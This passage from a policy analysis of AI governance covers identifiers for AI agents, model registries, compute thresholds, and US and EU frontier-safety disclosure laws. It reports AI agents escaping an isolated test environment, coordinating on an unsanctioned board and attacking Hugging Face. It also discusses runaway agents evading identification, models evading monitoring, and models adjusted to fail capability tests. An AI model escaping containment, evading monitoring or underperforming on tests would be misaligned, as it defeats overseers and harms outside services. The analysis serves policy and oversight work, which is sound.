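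The deployer, the company that runs the agent for its users, is the obvious issuer because it sees each new session begin and handles everything the agent sends. People who download a model and run it at home have no deployer, so Chan and colleagues suggest a service for them modeled on Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that automatically gives websites free security certificates.

### How others check it, use it and cancel it

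Anyone can copy an identifier, so a service needs a way to check that it belongs to the agent using it. Chan and colleagues describe three kinds of attack. Someone could alter an identifier on its way to the service, invent one and attribute it to a respectable company, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. The encryption that websites already use prevents the first kind.

Digital signatures address the second attack. The issuer signs the identifier with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which lets anyone check the signature but not forge it. To prevent the third attack, software can bind the identifier to each message the agent sends, so the check fails if someone moves the identifier to another message. These methods show who issued an identifier, but not whether the information attached to it is correct. By April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released several new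 versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's original documentation.

The identifier alone doesn't identify anyone who can pay damages, because AI agents aren't legal persons. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls the missing step identity binding, which means verifying the legal identity of a person or company and linking it to the agent. License plates work in a similar way, since other drivers see only the number but the authorities can look up the owner. An intermediary could hold the name and release it only for a good reason, such as a lawsuit.

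When an agent causes trouble, the service reports the agent's identifier to the deployer. One spam complaint may look trivial, but if a forum, a search engine and a shop all report the same identifier, the deployer can see a pattern that none of them could see alone. The deployer can then stop the agent, tell the user, and add the case to the incident record linked to the identifier.

The issuer can also revoke the identifier, so that services that check it will refuse the agent. Without a shared identifier, a service can cancel the access key it issued, but the agent can still open an account somewhere else. Chan and colleagues leave open when an issuer should revoke a certificate. An agent's age might be one reason, since a claim about how it will behave becomes less reliable the longer it runs. Revocation doesn't shut an agent down. A deployer can do that on its own computers, but an agent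 on a private computer keeps running, although fewer services will accept it.

### One agent, three investigations

Suppose a small firm that compares drug prices tells an AI agent to collect prices from every pharmacy in the country as fast as it can. The agent opens an account with a web hosting company, rents 50 servers with a prepaid card, and sends so many requests that a pharmacy chain's ordering system goes down for two days. The chain loses $400,000 and calls the police, though nobody meant any harm.

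If the agent had no identifier, the hosting company's records contain a name and email address that the agent typed in, the number of the prepaid card, and a cloud computing company's IP address. The investigators may not realize an agent was involved and may start looking for a human extortionist. They can demand records from the card issuer and the cloud company, probably with a warrant, but each answer may only lead to another company. They might find the firm in a few weeks, or they might never find it.

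Now suppose the agent's software added a line to every request, naming the agent and the AI company that runs it. The investigators then know which company to ask, and if it finds the session in its logs, they have nearly solved the case. But anyone can type such a line. If the company finds nothing, either its logs are incomplete or someone else used its name. The investigators then have only the card and the IP address to go on, and they may have spent a week suspecting the wrong company.

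With a cryptographic identifier, the hosting company can check three things before it opens the account: that the deployer's signature is valid, that nobody has revoked the identifier, and that an intermediary has linked the agent to a verified legal identity. It doesn't learn whose identity that is, and it keeps a record of the checks. When the pharmacy chain complains about the servers, the hosting company finds the identifier and sends it to the deployer, which stops the agent and any others the agent has started. The deployer also revokes the identifier so that the agent can't rent servers elsewhere. The investigators get a court order, and the intermediary gives them the firm's name. The deployer's logs show that the firm asked for prices and didn't ask for an attack.

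The investigators still don't know who should pay. The firm may blame the deployer for an agent that didn't slow down when it should have, and the deployer may blame the firm's instructions. If the investigators find in the logs that a malicious web page hijacked the agent, both may be victims. A thief who stole the firm's key could also have made an innocent company look guilty, which is why Chan and colleagues say that identifiers should probably not be the only evidence in an investigation.

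### What exists so far

Most agents are still at one of the first two stages. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025:

| Practice | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented default of disclosing that they are AI | 21 |
| Publish stable identifying text and IP addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Use identifying text like that of the Chrome browser, from ordinary home or local addresses | 6 |
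| Can watermark the media they generate | 3 |
| Sign their requests cryptographically | 1 |

Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and correspondence and did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose what they are even though their documentation doesn't mention it. Companies that sell agents to other businesses generally leave disclosure to those customers. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. A website can check the signature against a public key to confirm that a request came from that product. This is stronger evidence than a line of text, but it doesn't identify the person using the product.

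DataDome, which sells protection against bots and so has a commercial interest in the problem, reports that 80 percent of AI agents don't properly identify themselves and that 80 percent of websites don't verify agents' identity.

Some developers have a commercial reason to make their agents hard to spot. Browser Use has advertised that its agent browses "like a human" and gets past systems that block bots. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent while shopping. Perplexity has argued that an AI assistant fetching something for a user works just like a human assistant, and so need not obey the instructions that websites post for automated visitors. The comparison is partly reasonable, since a person who sends a human assistant to a shop doesn't have to announce it, but an AI agent can visit far more shops in a minute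 than a human assistant can.

Most of the technology for identifying agents already exists. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the standards, engineers mostly treat agents like other programs on a company's servers. The SPIFFE framework gives each running program a certificate, and OAuth, already common on the web, lets a user grant a program limited access without sharing a password. Model Context Protocol, which 20 of the 30 agents in the index support, connects agents to outside tools and relies on OAuth. One proposal adds a credential that names both the agent and its owner. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a prototype that combines a biometric check of the operator with a cryptographic proof that the agent is running the approved code. In online shopping, Akamai points to Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Skyfire's Know Your Agent as ways for merchants to verify whom an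 agent represents.

In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, asked for comments on a plan to adapt such standards to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) raises questions that engineers have yet to settle, such as how to issue and revoke an agent's keys, and how to tie its actions to a human's approval so that nobody can deny them later. The plan covers agents that organizations run within their own systems. It leaves "external agents from untrusted sources" for later, which is what the drug-price agent was to the pharmacy. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 responses, but that its demonstration project was still at the planning stage in November. Doug Cossa, a federal intelligence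 official, said in August that the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of agents (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

The disclosure and labeling laws in Europe, China and California do not require an agent to carry an identifier that leads to a responsible person. Chan and colleagues suggest that identifiers could become part of the duty in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. China's labels go into files, so they don't cover actions such as a purchase or a break-in. Singapore's government published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026.

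In July 2026 US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), the bill would have the Federal Trade Commission keep a registry of trusted agents and require agents to show websites that they have valid authorization. Paubox, an email security company, reports that the draft would also require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity. The Commission could remove violators from the registry but couldn't stop platforms from dealing with them.

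### Careless owners and runaway agents

For fraud and liability, identifiers help mainly with agents whose owners follow the rules. They are still very useful, because many people whose agents cause damage will, like the drug-price firm, be careless rather than criminal. A shop can let in an identified agent knowing that someone will be held responsible for what it does, and an insurer can look up the agent's record.

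Criminals will avoid identifiers where they can, but identity checks still make some frauds harder. Chan and colleagues mention a man who took millions of dollars from Spotify by generating music and setting up fake accounts to stream it. That would have been much harder if each account had to belong to a different verified person.

Certificates can also attract untrustworthy applicants. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. TRUSTe often didn't do the checks it claimed to do, and dishonest sites had a lot to gain from looking honest. A registry of trusted agents could have the same problem if its officials collect forms without verifying them.

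Loss of control is harder to address, because the agent that people most need to stop is one without a valid identifier. On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI reported that its agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the agents had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, then exploited many vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's systems. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack.

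Hugging Face couldn't have prevented the break-in by refusing agents without identifiers, because the agents didn't ask for access. Identifiers might have helped afterward. If equipment outside the agents' control had signed everything that left OpenAI's test environment, Hugging Face could have seen whose agents they were. The operators of the Australian Medicare portal that an OpenAI agent breached in June could have identified its source the same way. But agents that find an unexpected way out of a test environment may also find a way around the signing equipment.

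Refusing to deal with unidentified agents is more useful against a runaway agent that needs something from other people. To keep operating, it might have to rent computers, move money or hire helpers, and it would usually get these by asking. The benefit depends on how many suppliers refuse. If 95 out of 100 hosting companies turn away unidentified agents, a runaway agent can go to one of the other five. But if only a few companies in the world sell something the agent needs, and all of them refuse, it may not be able to get it.

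This favors strict rules for a short list of services. Chan and colleagues prioritize scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals. Large cloud companies are another good place to check, because they can notice when someone uses enough computing power to run a great many agents. *IDs for AI Systems* adds large financial transactions and services that let an agent contact people, such as telephone networks and sites for hiring freelancers.

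But even a strict service can refuse only the agents it recognizes. An agent without an identifier can pretend to be a human customer, and the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs have become unreliable. A service that wants to keep out unidentified agents may therefore have to make humans prove they are human. That is a small burden on someone opening a bank account, who must show identification anyway, but a large one on someone posting in a forum. A good check can still fail if an agent steals a valid identifier or persuades a person to buy things for it.

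Chan and colleagues also propose separate interfaces for agents, called agent channels. If a malicious program were spreading from agent to agent, a bank could close its agent channel and keep serving people through its website. Most agents would use the channels if they were faster and more reliable than websites built for humans. Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that shifting agents to these channels might be easier before they became good at using human websites. An agent trying to avoid control would keep using the human websites, so agent channels are better at containing accidents than at stopping a system that resists.

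The two concerns therefore lead to different rules. In 2024 Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments in which services might slow down agents without identifiers but would not block them. That seems about right for fraud and liability, since a website can accept a few bad transactions and recover the money later. Slowing an agent down is not enough if it is ordering the ingredients of a weapon, because one successful order may be too many. A legislator worried about extinction would want a few dangerous services to refuse unidentified agents by default, and would care much less whether a restaurant's booking page did.

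### Privacy, anonymity and the power of platforms

If agents run people's errands, a record of what an agent did could reveal much about its owner's life, including medical appointments, political donations and purchases. A government could force a deployer to hand over such records, and thieves could steal them. Companies could also use identifiers to follow agents from site to site, as they now follow people with cookies. Short errands would be hard to link because each session would get its own identifier, but an agent that worked for the same person for months could reveal a lot. Attackers could also use identifiers to pick out valuable agents and plant malicious instructions on the websites those agents visit.

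Chan and colleagues reply that officials should collect only as much information as an activity's risk justifies. Statistical summaries are enough for many purposes, and an investigator who wants a name could be required to show an independent adjudicator a compelling need for it. These limits are sensible, but they do little to protect someone whose own government is the threat, and they work much better for a short list of dangerous services than for a rule covering the whole internet.

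Some people also have good reasons to use agents anonymously. A whistleblower may want an agent to send documents to a reporter, and people often try out unpopular ideas under a false name. Chan and colleagues agree that identity binding isn't appropriate everywhere, and point out that a credential could show that a real person is responsible for an agent without showing who. This would help a website that only wants to keep out fake crowds, but not the pharmacy chain, which needs a name to sue. The credential is useful for liability only if somebody can uncover the name, and the whistleblower would then have to trust that person and the courts.

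The third objection is that a few certified deployers could gain too much power. If banks, shops and cloud companies accepted only agents from those deployers, users would have to go to them, even ones that kept excessive logs or didn't support the user's language. To reduce this risk, Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards, open-source tools, and free certificates for people who run their own agents. Another option is for courts to be more lenient with users who adopted the standards, rather than for services to refuse everyone who didn't.

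Free automatic certificates would weaken the protection against runaway agents, though. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a website, not that a responsible person is accountable for it. An equivalent for agents would give a certificate to any program that requested one. Checking each applicant's legal identity would fix this, but it takes time and money, and large companies that already know who their customers are could do it most cheaply.

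Identification also makes it easier for a platform to exclude rivals. An online shop that can recognize every agent can turn away those that compete with its own. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* describes how the discussion draft of Warner's bill would limit this. A platform that offers its own agent would have to give competitors an equivalent interface, and could block an agent only if it was unregistered, if it repeatedly enabled malicious activity, or if the user withdrew consent. These rules address the fear of monopoly well, but the word "repeatedly" is worrying for loss of control, because a platform that saw a registered agent start copying itself to new computers might have no clear right to block it the first time.

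## Registering models, systems and developers

Warner's registry would list AI agents, while existing government registers list uses of AI, algorithms that reach the public, models, or the companies that build them. An official can't learn how a model did in its safety tests from a list of company addresses, so the choice of what to list matters at least as much as the decision to have a register.

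The table compares six of them. *Article 49* and *Annex VIII* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) contain the rules for Europe's database of high-risk systems. New York's rules are in section 1428 of its General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), and the law firm Greenberg Traurig summarizes a similar law in *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes China's filings and the reporting duty that President Biden created by executive order in 2023.

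| Register | Who must file, and when | What they file | Who can see it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses: EU high-risk database | Sellers of AI for sensitive uses such as hiring and policing, before sale; public bodies, before use | Name, purpose, data used, how the system works, instructions | The public, except for police, migration and border systems | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
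| Algorithms and services: China | Providers of algorithms that generate content or could sway or mobilize the public, within ten days of launch | Provider's name, field of use, self-assessment report | The authorities; the public sees basic entries | Up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000 |
| Models: EU notification | Developers of general-purpose models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, within two weeks of knowing it | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | The Commission, which publishes a list of the models | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
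| Models: US executive order, 2023 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Training plans, security measures, who holds the trained model, safety test results | The federal government | Those of the Defense Production Act |
| Companies: New York | Large frontier developers, before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state | Names, offices, main owners, three contacts | The public sees a list of filers without the contacts | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid fees |
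| Companies: Illinois | As in New York | As in New York, in outline | A state agency | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid fees |

Only China's filings and the EU's model notifications operate today. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, the New York and Illinois requirements start in January 2027, and the EU's database is behind schedule.

### Europe's list of uses

Most of the European database will be open to anyone, according to the European Commission's *Article 71*. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to describe what the software is for, what data it uses and roughly how it works.

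A company that decides its product isn't high-risk even though it falls into a sensitive category, for example because it does only a narrow clerical task, still has to register it. The European Commission proposed abolishing that duty in November 2025, but the proposal did not make it into the final law, as the law firm Lewis Silkin reports in *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The European Union's final regulation calls the registration of such systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but shortens the form. Companies no longer have to summarize why they think a product isn't high-risk or list the countries where they sell it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII* preserves the wording of both deleted fields.

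For example, if a firm registers a program that sorts job applications into folders, an official in Dublin will be able to see from the entry which exemption the firm relied on, but not its reasons or whether anyone in Ireland can buy the program. The firm must keep a written assessment, and the official can ask for it. But an official needs to suspect a problem before asking, and the deleted summary was the part of the form most likely to raise suspicion.

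Private companies that only use a high-risk system don't have to register, but public bodies must, and they must include a summary of how the system may affect people's fundamental rights. Someone turned down for a city job could therefore learn from the database that the city uses a program to rank applicants, but couldn't find this out about a supermarket that rejected them.

Police, migration and border systems go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Entries in this section omit the description of the system's data and logic and the summary of its effects on rights, both of which public entries include. Companies register AI for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, with national governments instead of in the common database.

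The 2026 regulation postponed the main duties for sensitive uses to December 2027. *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026) reports that the database won't open until mid-to-late 2027. A hiring program already on sale when the rules start will be exempt unless its maker significantly changes the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For some years, the database may therefore cover new products better than the ones most employers use.

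### Audiences and addresses

China's register dates from 2021. According to McKernon and colleagues, its main purpose is to manage AI's effect on public opinion and prevent disruption to society. A news app's recommendation algorithm belongs in the register if it can stir up a large audience, however little computation its training took. Chinese regulators also review public chatbots before launch, so the filing for a chatbot is much like a licence.

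New York will not ask developers for information about their algorithms or models. Its form covers the company's names and offices, its main owners, and three contacts for officials. A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the ownership of a model or any important detail changes. The text published by the New York State Senate also requires "all the information required by the office" that keeps the register. This presumably lets the office ask for a list of models, but nothing obliges it to.

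The ownership questions are, oddly, much stricter for privately held developers than for publicly traded ones. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must name only owners of 50 percent or more, and many such companies have none. Once a developer lists its shares, the form becomes much less useful to an official worried that a foreign government might quietly buy into the company.

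The law forbids a large developer to work on a frontier model in New York without a current statement. This is weaker than licensing, because section 1428 gives the office no ground for refusing a complete statement, and the fine is small. Illinois has the same fine, and its law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Greenberg Traurig. A full year of fines would cost a company just above that threshold $365,000, or less than a tenth of 1 percent of its revenue.

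Developers in Illinois will file with the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. This suits a register used mainly to find the right person to call in a crisis. Both states require developers to report on safety separately from registration.

### How a threshold works

Officials who want to register models first have to decide which ones. The usual test is the amount of computation used in training, and a common approximation is:

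training FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and training tokens are the words and pieces of words that developers train it on. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, then about four more per parameter to work out how to correct the model.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, close to the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, to train. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission, whose threshold is 10^25, but the American state laws start at 10^26 and wouldn't apply. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both thresholds.

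A major advantage of a computation threshold is that developers can apply it before training starts, whereas a capability test needs an existing model. A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens in advance, so it knows whether it will exceed the threshold and can tell a regulator months before anyone can examine the finished model.

### Why computation is a poor guide to danger

Chemical regulators face a similar choice. McKernon and colleagues describe an EU register of every substance a company makes or imports in amounts above one tonne a year, and a US register of laboratories that handle particular dangerous germs and toxins. Weight is easy to measure, but a gram of some toxins is more dangerous than a tonne of salt. A list of named substances tracks danger much better, provided officials know what to put on it. Officials mostly don't yet know what to put on such a list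 for AI, so they use a measure closer to weight.

A threshold based on computation goes out of date as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of it. Guha and colleagues point out that better algorithms have allowed smaller models to do tasks that once required a frontier model. A fixed threshold will miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch, while a regulator who keeps lowering it will have a growing number of models to oversee.

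The formula's result also depends on a model's design. Many developers build models that use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If a trillion-parameter model uses 100 billion parameters per token, training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the earlier figure. That is barely above the European threshold and far below the American one, although the model may be much more capable than an ordinary model trained with the same computation.

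A model's abilities also change after training. Developers can retrain it on a small amount of specialized data, users can find better ways to prompt it, and either can connect it to other software. A regulator might decide that a model is too weak to need registration and discover a year later that a new tool has made it dangerous.

Small specialized systems may be the worst gap in rules based on compute thresholds. Guha and colleagues cite researchers who ran a drug-discovery model on their own server and told it to look for poisons. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold for toxicity, including the nerve agent VX. Biden's order partly addressed this gap by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general threshold. It set no lower threshold for chemistry models.

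Capability tests would be better in principle, but companies can game them to raise or lower a model's score. A model may do well on a published test because its training data included the answers, and so be registered without being especially capable. A developer that wants to avoid registration could adjust a model to fail the test while keeping its abilities. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to score a model's potential to cause a catastrophe. For now, computation seems the least bad way to decide which general-purpose models to examine, as long as nobody treats a model below the computation threshold as safe.

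None of this helps with discrimination, since even a tiny program can reject job applicants unfairly. Europe's approach of listing regulated uses makes much more sense for that problem.

### Making unregistered models unusable

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) made the best-known early case for a register of models. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, had advised OpenAI since 2018. She and her co-authors wrote that governments knew only what companies chose to disclose, and that even the companies could only guess at what their competitors had. They thought it undemocratic for only a few executives to know what was coming.

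One proposal called for each country to register models at least slightly more capable than GPT-4, then the most advanced model on the market. Developers would report a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not have to hand over the model itself. Unlike the registers in European plans of the time, this one would be confidential, to protect trade secrets. Offering or using an unregistered model would be illegal.

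Hadfield and colleagues expected registration to separate scrupulous developers from the rest. They thought nearly everyone who registered would be harmless, but a company that went out of its way to avoid such a simple duty would deserve scrutiny. This works only if officials can find that company by other means, such as through its sales or chip purchases, because they can't tell from the register alone whether a model is unregistered or doesn't exist.

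McKernon and colleagues, a group that includes Hadfield, worked the idea out in detail. A developer would have to register a model before giving the public access to it if the model met any of these conditions:

- It took at least 10^26 FLOP to train.
- Its developer trained it on at least 10^14 tokens, or 100 trillion.
- It uses at least one trillion parameters at once.
- It took at least 10^23 FLOP, and either its training data came mainly from a high-risk field or it makes dangerous work in such a field easier. The fields are nuclear technology, chemistry that affects people, biology, cyberattacks, and the ability of a system to copy or improve itself.

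The numbers were chosen in 2024 to leave out every model released before that year. The last condition now looks very broad. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 floating-point operations, and many models trained with more compute than that write code well enough to help a beginner with a cyberattack. A regulator would have to define "easier" quite strictly to keep the register short.

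For each model, the developer would file:

- the company's legal name, address and emergency contacts
- the number of parameters, the computation, and the amount, type and origin of the training data
- a general description of the design and hardware
- whether outsiders can download the model, and how the company protects it from theft
- the results of any tests the company ran
- what the model is for, and how the company watches for trouble after release

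The last item includes the warning signs the company monitors, the level at which it acts, and when it informs the government. Someone worried about loss of control would learn far more from this form than from New York's.

McKernon and colleagues would require developers to share the results of any tests they carried out, but wouldn't require any particular test, because they thought the available ones too immature. They hoped to add compulsory tests once better ones existed. Until then, a company could avoid reporting dangerous behavior by not looking for it. Casper and colleagues found lawyers advising businesses not to put a product's dangers in writing, and this rule would give companies one more reason to follow that advice.

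Developers would check their entries twice a year. To save paperwork, they could group similar models into a family and file a full entry only when a new version exceeded the family's previous high in size, computation or training data by, say, 20 percent. Officials would have to compare each version with the last full entry, because comparing it only with the previous version would let a developer double a model's computation in four steps of 19 percent without filing another full entry.

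The most original part of the design is that businesses would have to check that a large model was registered before using it, much as American pharmacies must check that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner. Each registered model would have a public number and a digital certificate to make checking easy. A phone maker that built an unregistered model into its products could face a fine, so it would demand proof of registration from the developer. Developers that failed to register would be fined a percentage of their annual turnover, which would hurt a rich company far more than a fine of $1,000 a day.

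This puts pressure on developers through their customers, and would probably work well for companies that sell to other businesses. McKernon and colleagues concede that prosecuting individual users would waste public resources. The approach also does nothing about developers that have no customers yet or that keep their strongest model for their own staff.

### When a model should go on the register

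Under this design, a company could build a very dangerous model, use it internally for a year and never register it. McKernon and colleagues acknowledged that a model could do harm before release if people lost control of it during testing or somebody stole it, and they pointed out that other industries register earlier. American companies must register new drugs before clinical trials and pesticides before manufacture, and nuclear facilities go through review from the design phase. They still chose to require registration only at public release, because early entries would be less accurate and many experimental models never reach the public.

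Those reasons are good if the concern is what customers might do with a model, but much weaker if it is loss of control, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment. Officials would have learned that the tests were going on even from an inaccurate early entry.

Biden's order came closest to solving this. It covered training that was planned or under way, including how companies protected it against sophisticated attackers. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers report every quarter and cover the next six months. McKernon and colleagues considered quarterly reports too burdensome and doubted that they would add anything useful for safety. Their own timetable could leave officials up to six months behind, a long time for a model that is still in training. No model had crossed the order's general threshold at the time of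 the Commerce proposal, and Trump revoked the order four months later, so there is almost no evidence of how well it would have worked.

### Forms that nobody checks

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, co-wrote both the 2023 call for a registry and the most thorough criticism of one. In it, Guha and colleagues warn that registration looks simple but takes a lot of work, because somebody has to verify what companies file. A developer may make claims about a model that only an in-depth audit could check, and regulators may have neither the staff nor the legal power to do one.

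Their best evidence comes from medicine. Sponsors of American clinical trials must record their results in a federal database, and can be fined thousands of dollars a day if they are late. A study found almost 55 percent of sampled trials in violation, yet health officials avoided punishing anyone. AI registration rules could easily go unenforced too. Heavier fines, like those McKernon and colleagues recommend, deter companies only if officials are willing to impose them.

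A register could also have too many entries to review. When Guha and colleagues wrote their article, Hugging Face alone offered more than 120,000 models. If 1 percent of them had to register, a small office would have 1,200 entries to read and could miss the few that mattered. This is a serious objection to any register with a low threshold, and to Europe's database, which covers every seller of AI for a long list of uses. It is a weak objection to a register that starts at 10^26 training operations, because so few companies can afford to build models that large.

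A high threshold is easier to evade, though. After the United States banned exports of the most powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell just below the limit. An AI developer could likewise stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP to stay out of the American states' rules. Guha and colleagues note that a regulator must then decide whether the company has avoided the risk, as the law intended, or only the paperwork. In this case the developer would almost certainly have avoided only the paperwork, since 1 percent less computation makes no real difference to what a model can do. The EU can partly address this problem by designating a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold.

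Registration can also reduce what officials know. Much of the public's understanding of large models comes from academics and volunteers who study and build open ones, and a long registration form might discourage them. Outside researchers also can't correct false entries in a confidential register. Hadfield and colleagues had good reasons to keep training methods secret, but a model's name, its developer and the date of its last safety test could be public without helping anyone copy the model.

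Guha and colleagues do see benefits when a government uses a register for something else. Incident reports are easier to compare if everyone calls a model by the same name. Some evidence suggests that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register, perhaps because they improved their internal checks. Developers could also register their safety tests before running them, as medical researchers do with trials. A company that announced a test of whether its model evades monitoring would find it hard to keep quiet about a bad result. Registering tests might help an official worried about loss of control more than any other addition to a register of models, and it would also discourage companies from hiding tests for bias.

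### Two officials with a problem to solve

If an official responsible for equal treatment hears that hiring software is rejecting qualified women, they could use Europe's database, once it opens, to find the ranking programs on sale, see what data they use and read their instructions. If the employer is a public body, the database would also include a summary of the effects on rights. But it won't show what share of men and women each program rejects, so the official would still have to get records from the employer. Since 2019, New York City has kept a register of the algorithms its own agencies use, and it later added details of training data, but the register doesn't cover private employers.

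The other registers would hardly help this official. China's self-assessment reports might include bias in an algorithm that recommends job advertisements to a large audience. The EU's list of powerful models and the two American lists of developers wouldn't cover hiring, and a firm that makes ranking software is unlikely to be a frontier developer.

If an official heard that a model had copied itself to computers outside its developer's network, New York's register would give them three people to call, which would be very useful on the first night. The EU's notifications would show which developers have models above 10^25 FLOP, so the official could ask whether the same thing had happened elsewhere. Neither contains test results or a description of how the developer protects the model. Biden's order would have provided both for the largest models. The design by McKernon and colleagues would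 also provide both, but only if the developer had already released the model to the public.

Suppose this official also wants to know which power grids rely on AI that the runaway model might attack. The European database leaves out critical infrastructure, so the official may have to ask 27 national governments.

The European form has no field for the general-purpose model a product runs on, and both officials would benefit from one. Many companies build their software on the same few large models. If the Commission learned that one of those models marks down women's applications, or had begun to evade its developer's monitoring, it couldn't use the database to find which registered products run on that model.

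## Making developers publish risk assessments and report incidents

New York's register will show officials whom to call about a dangerous model, but not the model's safety test results or whether it has already misbehaved. The developer usually learns this first, so three American states have passed laws requiring developers of frontier models to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk and to report certain incidents to officials. The European Union has a code of practice with similar aims.

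Fear of catastrophe has influenced these laws more than it has influenced any other narrow rules. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the state's bill, cites the 2023 statement on extinction when explaining how people might lose control of AI.

### How safety duties became a duty to publish

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, would have done much more than require disclosure. It covered models that took 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against attackers, be able to shut the whole system down, and take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. A new state board would have written guidance and set standards for compulsory outside audits.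 Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer planned to train a covered model.

A developer whose model killed or injured someone, or damaged property, could have been fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the computation used to train it, or up to 30 percent for a repeat offense. If that computation cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

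Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialized models turned out to be just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

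Newsom then asked for advice from a group of experts led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the data scientist Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former judge who had helped write the 2023 proposal for a model registry. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and outside evaluation. It compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and hid it.

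Senate Bill 53 put part of this advice into law in 2025. Legislators weakened it during drafting to satisfy opponents. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made companies' assessments of internally used models confidential. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to cases in which someone is hurt. Finally, they dropped a requirement for yearly outside audits. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the AI auditing industry, which the committee's earlier *SB 53* analysis called nascent, time to grow.

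Newsom's main objection to the old law also applies to the new one. The new law keeps the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, applies only to general-purpose models, and places most duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It would not cover the drug-discovery model that designed nerve agents. But the objection is weaker against a law that only requires disclosure, since requiring reports on one kind of model doesn't stop anyone from regulating another. The legislators wrote that smaller developers might need another law.

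New York and Illinois followed the same template. New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, then replaced its text with language much closer to California's law. Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that SB 315 is the first law in the country to require independent audits of frontier developers.

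The state rules in the table come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois text is the engrossed one, a version from before final passage.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
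| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Models | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Normally above 10^25 FLOP |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
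| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit | Outside testing of the model, with exceptions |
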